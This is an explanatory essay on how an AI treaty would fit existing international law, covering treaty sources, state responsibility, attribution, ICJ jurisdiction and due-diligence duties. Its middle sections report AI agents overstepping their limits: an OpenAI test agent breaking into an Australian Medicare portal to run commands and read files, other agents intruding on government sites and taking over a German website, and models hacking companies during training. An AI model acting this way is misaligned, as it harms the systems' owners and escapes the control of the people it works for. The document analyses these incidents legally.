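# How an AI treaty would fit into existing international law

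## What international law already exists for an AI treaty to fit into?

International law is the body of rules that bind states in their dealings with one another. It covers many subjects, including trade, war, human rights, the oceans and pollution that crosses borders, and nearly all of it is older than modern AI. No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state or a company may build, though researchers and campaigners have drafted several. International law already has rules about which promises count as law, which states a treaty binds, what a state owes when it breaks a duty, and when a court may judge it. Those rules would apply to an AI treaty by default, and drafters who wanted different ones would have to write them into the treaty, where the law allows it.

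Unlike domestic legal systems, international law has no legislature. The closest thing is the UN Security Council, whose orders on threats to peace can bind every UN member. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such an order. So law between states comes almost entirely from what states agree to and what they habitually do.

### Where the rules come from

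Lawyers usually begin with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Formally, the article is only an instruction to the judges about what law to apply in disputes between states, but in practice lawyers use it as the list of the sources of international law. The main sources are treaties, custom and general principles.

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be legally binding, whether it is called a convention, a protocol or a covenant. Article 38 describes treaty rules as those "expressly recognized by the contesting states", so a judge must find that both sides of the dispute accepted a rule before applying it.

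Customary international law is unwritten. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes it as "a general practice accepted as law". States must generally behave in a certain way, and they must do so because they believe the law requires or permits it, rather than out of convenience or courtesy. Lawyers disagree about how to prove the second condition. Custom matters a great deal for AI because it can bind states that have not signed a treaty. The customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states from activities on one's own territory is the most obvious candidate for an existing rule that covers dangerous AI development.

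General principles are ideas found across national legal systems, such as the duty to act in good faith or to repair damage one has wrongfully caused. Judges use them mainly to fill gaps in the law. It would be hard to derive a cap on AI training from them.

Article 38 also mentions court decisions and the writings of leading scholars, but only as "subsidiary means" for working out what the rules are. A judgment of the Court binds only the states in that case. Judges still often cite earlier judgments, which is why people cite old disputes about smelters, mines and rivers in arguments about AI. The article does not rank treaties above custom or custom above treaties. A state can have the same duty under both, and if it leaves the treaty, it still has the duty under custom.

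### Soft law

Most of what governments have agreed about AI is soft law: declarations, principles and voluntary commitments that are not legally binding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, issued AI principles in 2019. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed with a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the G7 countries produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists these efforts and notes that many of them rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. It also lists one exception, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is a treaty.

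The OECD principles are not legally binding. If a government breaks its commitment to them, other governments can complain and its reputation may suffer. But it has committed no legal wrong, so nobody can demand compensation or claim a right to retaliate.

Soft law can still matter legally, because treaty drafters borrow its wording and a declaration can serve as evidence of what states believe the law to be. Its value as evidence depends heavily on what it is about. *The Landmark UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (Aitken, 2026) describes a declaration that records an international consensus on legal questions, including the continuing statehood and UN membership of countries that the sea submerges. In that declaration, governments took a position on what the law is. A government that signs "voluntary commitments" on AI comes close to doing the opposite, because by calling them voluntary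 it signals that it does not regard them as law.

Participation in international AI governance has also been uneven. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN advisory body's comparison of the most prominent efforts, which found that the seven G7 countries belonged to all of them and more than a hundred states belonged to none. The resulting documents are weak evidence of a worldwide legal conviction, since most states had no part in them.

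### Duties, and what follows from breaking them

International lawyers distinguish primary rules, which set out how states must behave, from secondary rules, which set out what happens when they don't. A ban on torture and a ceiling on tariffs are both primary rules. Secondary rules apply once somebody alleges a breach, and they are broadly the same whether the dispute concerns torture or tariffs. According to Bodansky and Crook in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, secondary rules determine when a state breaches an obligation and what the legal consequences are.

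The standard text of the secondary rules is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts who write down and develop international law. Article 1 makes a state responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts. Article 2 defines such an act as an action or omission that the law attributes to the state and that breaches one of the state's obligations. Omissions are important for AI because private companies build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and a government is most likely to be accused of failing to act.

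The articles on state responsibility are not a treaty. In December 2001 the UN General Assembly commended them to governments and left open whether to turn them into a treaty, which has still not happened. Courts rely on them anyway because they consider much of the text to reflect customary international law.

Suppose a treaty requires every party to stop companies on its soil from training AI models above a certain size, and a company in one of those states does it anyway. The treaty supplies the primary rule, and its wording determines whether the government's failure to step in counts as a breach. If it does, the secondary rules of state responsibility determine what the government owes the other parties and what they may do about it, unless the treaty sets special rules of its own. A treaty that doesn't mention remedies can therefore still have legal consequences for a state that breaches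 it. But the secondary rules have no effect without a primary rule for a state to break.

### A treaty binds only the states that join it

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets out the rules for treaties. It came into force in 1980 and has 119 parties. Article 34 contains the basic rule that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent.

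The next articles set stricter consent rules for obligations than for rights. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on an obligation only if the treaty's parties intended to create it and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, a non-party is presumed to accept a right unless it indicates otherwise. An AI treaty could therefore offer non-parties access to safety research without much formality, but it could not require them to admit inspectors without their written consent. Article 37 limits how far the parties can later revoke or change these obligations and rights.

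Article 38 of the convention, which is unrelated to Article 38 of the Court's Statute, covers the exception that a treaty rule can become binding on non-parties if it also becomes customary law. The treaty itself still does not bind them, but they owe a customary duty with the same content. For example, the United States signed the Vienna Convention and never ratified it, but accepts that many of its rules apply as custom.

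A treaty binds only the states that join it, which is tolerable for most subjects. A country that stays out of a treaty on recognising diplomas mostly hurts its own graduates. AI is harder because a single non-party might be enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without worldwide enforcement, it estimates that the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but if they are even roughly right, an AI treaty needs either to include nearly every capable state or to have some lawful way to deal with those outside it. Customary law is unlikely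 to form quickly enough.

### Why no court has automatic jurisdiction

The International Court of Justice in The Hague can decide a case only if the states on both sides have consented. Only states can be parties to its cases, so an AI company can neither sue nor be sued there.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) sets out three ways states can consent to the Court's jurisdiction. They can agree to submit a particular dispute after it has arisen, as the United States and Canada did over a maritime boundary in 1981. They can join a treaty with a clause that sends future disputes about that treaty to the Court. Or they can file a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with any other state that has done the same.

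Few of the states that matter most for AI have made the standing declaration. According to a 2025 United Nations budget document, all 193 UN members are parties to the Court's Statute, but only 74 have accepted its jurisdiction as compulsory. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists Britain, Germany, India and Japan. The United States and France appear in brackets because their acceptances have ended, the American one in 1985, and China and Russia do not appear. Many declarations also exclude some disputes. Canada's, for example, excludes disputes with other members of the Commonwealth, so Canada and Britain cannot use their declarations to sue each other.

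The remaining basis for jurisdiction is treaty clauses, and states can opt out of those too. In March 2025 Sudan brought a case against the United Arab Emirates at the International Court of Justice, alleging breaches of the Genocide Convention in Darfur. Both states belong to the convention, and its Article IX sends disputes to the Court. But the Emirates had joined in 2005 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept that article. Two months after Sudan filed, the Court repeated in *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025) that it has jurisdiction over states only to the extent that they have consented. It found the reservation clear and valid, and removed the case from its list.

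In the same order, the judges noted that the reservation affected only their own jurisdiction and did not change the Emirates' duties about genocide. A state can therefore be bound by a rule that no court can enforce against it. A country harmed by an American or Chinese AI developer today would ordinarily face this problem, since it might have a good legal claim but no court to take it to. Treaty negotiators could change this with a dispute clause, and after Sudan's experience they would be wise to forbid reservations to it.

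### What a draft AI treaty contains

Most proposals for AI treaties start with a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), but they differ in severity. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Among the strictest and most detailed texts is the 2025 draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Its annotated version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new international agency before they begin. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover models of a size that developers have already trained. To make cheating hard, states would have to move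 every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into declared facilities that the agency monitors. Research into better training methods or more efficient AI chips would be monitored or banned, because such advances let developers do more with less computation. There would be a presumption against selling any AI chips to non-parties. If there were credible evidence that someone, inside the treaty or outside it, was trying to build superintelligence, parties could take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, up to military strikes on the hardware.

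The draft acknowledges limited expertise in international law, and some of its provisions fit poorly with existing law. The parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as an act of aggression. A non-party has made no such promise, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention the parties cannot make it on the non-party's behalf. The draft also appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but a group of states cannot widen that right against a non-party by agreement among themselves. The draft sends disputes between parties to the agency's executive council and does not provide for a court. Two parties with standing declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, such as Britain and Japan, might still be able to bring a dispute about the treaty there. The United States and China could do so only by giving new consent.

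These gaps raise two questions. What do states owe one another when their AI developers endanger people abroad and no AI treaty is in force? If states conclude one, how will it work alongside the trade agreements, human-rights treaties, laws of war and other AI instruments that already bind them?

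## When is harm done by an AI system the act of a state?

A state is not automatically responsible for what private companies in its territory do. If an American company's AI system causes harm in Australia, Australia has a claim against the United States only if the United States itself broke an obligation. The most direct way to show this is to prove that the law treats the harmful act as an act of the United States, which is called attribution. If attribution fails, the United States may still have broken a separate duty to prevent harm by private parties, but that claim has different requirements.

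Lawyers had to discuss this question using invented examples until June 2026, when an AI system built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, provided a real one.

### The intrusion into Medicare's statistics portal

In an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent (a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on its own) had to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

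OpenAI later explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

The company says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' past activity. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from entry to discovery and another 30 from discovery to warning. The company warned the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The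 prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September. OpenAI told ABC News that its models "took actions we did not intend" (*'Extreme concern'*, 2026), and it apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the intrusions were accidental and "not super sophisticated" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have found out about the Medicare intrusion without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

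Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. He said a taskforce would investigate whether anyone had broken Australian law. Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, international law alone determines whether a state has committed an international wrong, so a finding under Australian law would not settle that question.

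OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government sites, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) lists the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department among those affected. It also reports that OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and tried and failed to get into the website of the US Department of Education. In the spring, a group of OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. Anthropic, another American developer, has reported four incidents of its own, including three in which its model hacked companies during training. No public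 account suggests that a government ordered any of these incidents.

### The attribution rules, applied to OpenAI

Under Article 2 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, Australia would have to prove that the intrusion was an act of the United States and that it broke an obligation the United States owed to Australia. The next articles set out the tests for whether an act counts as a state's own.

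Under Article 4, everything a state's organs do in their official capacity is an act of the state. An organ can be a ministry, a court, a parliament, an army or a town council, and its rank doesn't matter. OpenAI is a private company under American law, so Article 4 does not cover it.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Standard examples are a private firm that guards prisoners and an airline that carries out immigration checks. The body's conduct is attributed to the state only if the body was exercising that authority at the time. Looking up Australian medical spending to test a model is not governmental authority in any ordinary sense. If OpenAI exercised such authority in another project, that would not make this test an act of the United States.

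Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ or an empowered body remains the state's act even when it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The classic example is the *Caire* case, decided in 1929, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when he couldn't pay. A French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible, though nobody had ordered this, because the men had used their official position. If OpenAI were an organ, its statement that the model did something unintended would not relieve the United States of responsibility. But Article 7 only extends Articles 4 and 5, so it does not turn a private company into an organ.

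Article 8 is the main basis for attributing private conduct to a state. It applies when a person or group carries out the conduct on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Nothing in the public record suggests that American officials asked for the test, knew about it or could have stopped it. General regulation doesn't meet the standard either, just as licensing an airline doesn't give a government control of each flight.

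Finally, Article 11 attributes private conduct to a state if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. There is no sign that the United States has done so.

So on the known facts, the intrusion was fairly clearly not an act of the United States under any of these articles. The same would be true of most harm from commercial AI models. Cases are harder when a government is closer to the developer.

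### How much control is enough?

Article 8 doesn't define control, and two international courts have disagreed about it.

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped plan their operations. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that this did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including mining Nicaraguan ports and supporting the contras.

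The UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a looser view in *Tadić* (1999). It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, because some charges depended on that. The appeals judges held that "overall control" was enough for an organised, hierarchical armed group. The state had to help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, not only pay for and equip it, but it did not have to direct each operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the tribunal still looked for specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards.

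In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to apply the looser test, overall control, to the massacre at Srebrenica. The Court refused and kept effective control. It accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but thought it would make states responsible for conduct too loosely connected to them. It also recognised an exception, under which a group counts as an organ of a state, whatever its formal status, if it is so completely dependent on the state that it is merely the state's instrument. The Bosnian Serb forces did not meet that test, so their genocide was not Serbia's act, although Serbia had broken its duty to prevent it.

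The choice between the overall control and effective control tests could decide an AI case. A government might give a company money and computing power, place officials inside it and help set its research plans. If judges extended *Tadić* from armed groups to companies, that might count as overall control, but it would not be effective control of a particular test run.

The main argument for overall control, the looser test, is that states can avoid responsibility by acting through proxies, and an injured state can rarely prove who ordered what. This applies strongly to AI. Stone notes that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs to understand an incident, and Australia depended on OpenAI even to learn that one had occurred. But overall control would also make states responsible for conduct they neither ordered nor knew about, and it might give governments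 a reason to keep their distance from AI companies they should be watching closely. An international court today would most likely apply effective control, because the International Court of Justice has considered overall control and rejected it.

Effective control is also hard to apply to AI agents. OpenAI itself did not know what its agent had done until 54 days later, so a government sponsoring such a test could argue that nobody had effective control of the operation.

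### Three variations

The case for attribution would be strongest if a government ministry had run the same agent on its own computers. The ministry is an organ of the state under Article 4, and its officials could not avoid attribution by saying that they had asked only for spending figures, because Article 7 covers conduct that goes beyond instructions. There is still some dispute about what counts as the state's "conduct" when the software chooses its own methods.

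Suppose instead that a company had built and tested the model under a defence contract. The contract alone does not make the company an organ of the state, and building software for the military isn't obviously an exercise of governmental authority. Running offensive cyber operations for the military could be, if the law of the state gave the company that power. Otherwise Australia would have to rely on Article 8. A specific instruction to get into the portal would be enough, but an instruction to research medical spending probably would not.

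According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state does not generally assume the risk that private persons will carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully. If they do, attribution depends on whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control of the operation, however, the conduct can be attributed to it even if those persons ignored its instructions.

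If an AI agent departs from its intended task and commits an intrusion, the intrusion is probably the state's act when a ministry runs the agent, but may not be when a contractor runs it for the ministry. Governments therefore have some legal incentive to outsource their riskiest AI work. An AI treaty could remove that incentive by making each party responsible for models that it funds or commissions.

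In the third variation, a private company's agent breaks into the portal without any government involvement, and the company's home government then takes over the operation. The leading precedent is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it treated the militants as agents of the state once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Approval alone is not enough under Article 11, so a minister would not adopt the agent's work just by calling it impressive. The government would very likely have adopted the operation if it took the stolen files, told the company to keep the access open and publicly defended the operation as its own. According to the Commission's commentary, courts can infer adoption from conduct, so a government could not always avoid it by staying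 silent.

### Who acts when the machine acts on its own?

In the first variation, no official decided to break into anything. Boutin (2022) argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that this matters because the law of state responsibility recognises only the conduct of human beings, acting alone or together. If no human action or omission contributed to a breach, there is nothing to attribute. Her solution is to look for an earlier human decision.

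In Boutin's analysis, the basis for attribution depends on how much control the operator has. If the operator has genuine control, as with an object-recognition aid used by someone who can also see the target, the basis is the operator's conduct. If the system runs by itself once someone activates it, as some air defences do, the basis is the decision to deploy it and the limits that commanders set. Other systems fall in between and recommend targets for a human to approve. The approval may be a formality if the operator can't check the recommendation in time. Attribution can then rest on the choice of the people who adopted the system, who had the time and authority to ask about its reliability.

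Boutin's fourth kind is a future system so independent that its conduct is only weakly linked to any human decision. A lawyer could then apply Article 8 and treat the AI itself as acting under the state's direction or control. Boutin considers this possible but objects to it, because it implies that machines are independent agents and supports giving them moral or legal personality. She would rather keep humans in the analysis.

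Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that military AI mostly raises no new difficulty for state responsibility. She tests this on a hypothetical incident in which villagers fleeing an attack at night run towards a military base, carrying machetes for protection, and an automated defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm the threat, and he authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without confirmation.

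In the first version, Pacholska considers it defensible to say that nobody broke the rule against attacking civilians, if the mistake was honest and reasonable and no further precautions were feasible. The resulting gap in responsibility comes from the rule about civilians, and would also exist if human sentries alone had made the mistake. In the second version, nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. The commander's decision to use such a system was wrongful, and because the commander is an organ of the state, the state is responsible.

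Boutin and Pacholska agree on most practical outcomes but differ on causation. Boutin argues that attribution depends on a causal link between human conduct and the breach. Pacholska says that state responsibility does not require such a link, because legal rules determine attribution. Her view is closer to the text of Article 2, which requires only attributable conduct and a breach, although causation does matter when a state claims compensation. But Boutin's point is hard to avoid if the only human act is a decision to switch on an AI system, because someone still has to explain why that decision, and not another, was the breach.

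Pacholska also proposes a change to the law. It can seem unfair to blame a commander when an approved system malfunctions in the conditions for which the military tested it, so she suggests that states should answer for fully autonomous weapons much as they answer for their organs. She relies on the International Court of Justice's 1949 *Reparation for Injuries* opinion, which broadly defined an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom the organisation acts. This legal sense of "agent" is unrelated to AI agents. Pacholska would extend the term to objects, but only for state responsibility, and denies that this would make machines legal or moral persons. She acknowledges that no one has applied the articles this way and that the details need more research.

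One objection is that the 1949 definition concerned people working for the UN, and "any person" is hard to read as including a gun. Another is that international law has no general rule making states responsible for their inanimate objects. It has special regimes, such as the one for space objects, which suggests that states write such rules by treaty when they want them. The argument from unfairness is also weaker than it looks, because state responsibility does not depend on anyone's guilt. A court can attribute a commander's decision to the state even if nobody punishes the commander.

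Still, the proposal would solve a problem in the Medicare example. If the ministry's only conduct was deciding to start a research task, that is hard to call an intrusion. Under the proposal, the agent's conduct would count as the ministry's own, so the intrusion itself would be the state's act. Pacholska was considering a more extreme case, weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation and that nobody can stop once they engage a target, and she noted in 2022 that these did not exist. The 2026 agents were not weapons, and OpenAI could presumably have switched them off. But they chose methods that nobody had authorised, which makes her question less remote than it was.

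### Responsibility for building and buying

A state can also be responsible before an AI system harms anyone. Boutin points out that developing a system in a government laboratory, or buying one, is itself an act of the state. Because the articles do not require damage, a state commits a wrong as soon as its development or purchase of a system breaches an obligation.

Boutin draws these obligations mainly from humanitarian law and human-rights law. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires parties to examine whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. She argues that this requirement can cover military AI that isn't a weapon, such as software that helps choose targets. States also have a general duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law. She derives from these duties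 what she calls compliance by design, which requires a state to build its legal obligations into a system from the start and test for compliance. If the system cannot comply, the state must stop it or redesign it so that humans make the relevant decisions.

Buyers have similar duties on her account. A defence ministry must seek information from the supplier and test what it buys, and it can't use trade secrecy or technical complexity as an excuse for not knowing. In the defence-contract variation, Australia could therefore avoid the control tests. It would need to prove only that the ministry had acquired or used the agent in breach of one of the ministry's own obligations.

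This route is useful but narrow. The United States has not ratified the First Additional Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty rule. A research agent that browses the web in peacetime also bears little resemblance to a method of warfare. And there may be no breach if the ministry tested carefully but missed the problem. Boutin raises the possibility of strict liability, which would make a state responsible for harm even if it had taken care, but she says this would require new rules.

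### Does an accidental intrusion breach sovereignty?

Even if a ministry had run the agent, Australia would still have to identify a rule that the ministry broke. The obvious candidate is the duty to respect other states' sovereignty, meaning their authority over their own territory and government. Van Benthem (2026), writing on the international-law blog EJIL: Talk!, asks in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* whether a state can breach this duty by accident. In her example, a state uses an AI model to defend itself, and the model, without its operators' knowledge, carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty.

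Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain regards it as a general principle that does not by itself prohibit particular cyber operations, while others, such as France, treat it as a rule. Van Benthem assumes for the sake of argument that the rule exists, and takes the two grounds of breach from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A state breaches the rule by infringing another state's territorial integrity, or by interfering with or usurping that state's inherently governmental functions.

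The Commission's articles do not generally require intent. According to the commentary, if an obligation has no mental element, only the state's act matters. Pacholska takes the same view, but her example of the villagers shows that a particular rule can contain a mental element. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but none of an intention to target civilians, and it did not find a violation on that basis.

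For territory, the rule on sovereignty probably doesn't require intent. In a 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops on Costa Rican land, even though Nicaragua regarded the land as its own. That precedent has limits, because Nicaragua meant to send its people there and was wrong only about who owned the land. With an AI agent, the officials may not have meant to enter anything.

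The articles' excuse for unforeseen events also suggests that accidental conduct can be wrongful, since the excuse would hardly be necessary otherwise. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible, but not if the state caused the situation or assumed the risk. A ministry that gave an agent live internet access and removed its usual safeguards would struggle to use this excuse, especially now that the 2026 incidents are public. According to *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), the opacity of AI systems can make mental states impossible to determine, which adds to a trend towards judging states by effects. If victims had to prove intent, states could avoid responsibility by leaving the decision to a machine.

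The second ground is less clear. Interference with government functions can happen by accident, but "usurping" them suggests that somebody meant to.

For the Medicare portal, severity might be a bigger obstacle to a claim than intent. The agent read some files, copied statistics and left a small test file. Marles said that the system had "not been in any way compromised". On a strict view, any unauthorised entry by a foreign state into a government server infringes sovereignty. Other views require physical damage, a loss of function or real disruption to government work. The Tallinn experts thought that remote spying in peacetime is not unlawful in itself. If a foreign ministry had run this agent, it might be legally responsible for everything the agent did, but Australia could still lose because the intrusion was too minor.

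## Must states stop private AI developers from harming other countries?

A state can break international law by failing to restrain a private company, even when the law does not treat the company's conduct as the state's own. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the court held Serbia responsible for failing to try to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, although the massacre itself was not Serbia's act. Australia could make a similar argument about the Medicare portal. It would need to show that the United States had a duty to control OpenAI's dangerous activities and did too little, but not that OpenAI acted for the United States.

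The International Court of Justice took this approach to private polluters in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), a non-binding advisory opinion. It said that a state with a duty to regulate companies is responsible for its own failure to do so, even if the companies' conduct cannot be attributed to the state. The court was answering some governments' argument that they could not be responsible for greenhouse gases that private companies emit.

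This argument works only if some rule obliges states to regulate AI companies for the benefit of people abroad. Two rules might do so. Under the Corfu Channel duty, named after a 1949 case, a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Under the no-harm principle, a state must prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control. Lawyers often merge the two, partly because both are duties of due diligence, which means the state must make a reasonable effort but need not succeed.

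### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. In its final *Trail Smelter* award (1941), the tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The award established that a state could have obligations to its neighbour over pollution from a private factory. It is a slightly weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for damage.

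The *Corfu Channel* case concerned naval mines rather than pollution. In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania, which watched that coast closely, must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow the use of its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

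UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions from the judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and it must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it. A danger's presence on a state's territory does not prove that the state knew of it. But the judges let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by inference, because Albania controlled the place where the evidence was.

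In 2001 the International Law Commission finished its Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility of the same year. They cover lawful but dangerous activities. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. The main addition was a procedure to follow before any harm occurs, in which the state authorises the activity, assesses its risks and notifies the countries it might affect.

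The Commission struggled to decide how much a government must know about a private company's risks. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that a 1989 draft bound a state only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. A later draft would have presumed that the state knew. Developing countries objected. They had in mind the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas escaped from a chemical plant in India controlled by the American company Union Carbide, and they argued that a host government may lack the knowledge and control to manage such a company's risks. Governments could now make much the same argument about AI labs, though it is less convincing from the United States than from a poor country dealing with a multinational.

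*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires a state to enforce its rules vigilantly as well as adopt them, and that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that could cause significant harm across a border. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duties under a river treaty to inform Argentina and negotiate before authorising the mill, but that Argentina had failed to prove unlawful pollution. A state can therefore break its procedural duties without breaking the duty to prevent harm.

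In the 2025 climate opinion, the Court held that the duty applies to the climate, even though the damage comes from many sources in every country and even if no single source matters much. It rejected the argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to its neighbour. It also held that states must regulate both public and private operators and must enforce and monitor the rules. It called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent".

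### Two different duties

Suppose a criminal gang in one country is breaking into a foreign tax office, and the victim's government tells the police where the gang's servers are. If the police do nothing, the complaint falls under the Corfu Channel duty. The victim does not need to show that anyone should have predicted the gang's activities, because the government knew about them and could have acted. Now suppose a laboratory in the same country plans experiments on a dangerous virus. A neighbour that wants the government to inspect the laboratory before they begin would rely on the no-harm principle, because nobody has violated anyone's rights yet.

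The no-harm principle therefore applies earlier than the Corfu Channel duty and demands more of states. But it requires a risk of significant harm, and nearly all the cases that developed it concern the environment. The Corfu Channel duty isn't limited to environmental harm, but it applies only if the state knows of the act and the act is contrary to another state's rights.

That last condition is hard to apply to private AI companies. The duty to respect Australia's sovereignty binds states, and OpenAI is not a state, so arguably its agent did nothing contrary to Australia's rights under international law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* avoids this problem by asking whether the operation would have been unlawful if the state it was launched from had carried it out itself. This seems right, since otherwise states would hardly ever have to stop private hackers. But the manual also requires serious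 adverse consequences for the other state, and reading some files and statistics probably isn't serious enough.

Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, proposes separating the ideas in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*. He would treat a state's obligation not to allow harmful activities within its jurisdiction as the general foundation. The environmental duty of prevention would be one application of it, with its own threshold of significant harm and its own assessments. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with that duty. If lawyers accepted this, states could have a duty about AI that resembled the environmental duty without copying all its details.

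### A small chance of disaster counts as a risk

Many people think a catastrophe from advanced AI is unlikely but possible, and the no-harm principle can cover risks of that kind. The 2001 prevention articles define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. A nuclear power station, for example, will probably never have a serious accident but still needs strict regulation.

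The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) repeats this definition almost word for word, which suggests that the definition is still widely accepted. The resolution is not authority for a rule about AI, because the Institute is a private association of leading international lawyers and the resolution covers only places such as the high seas.

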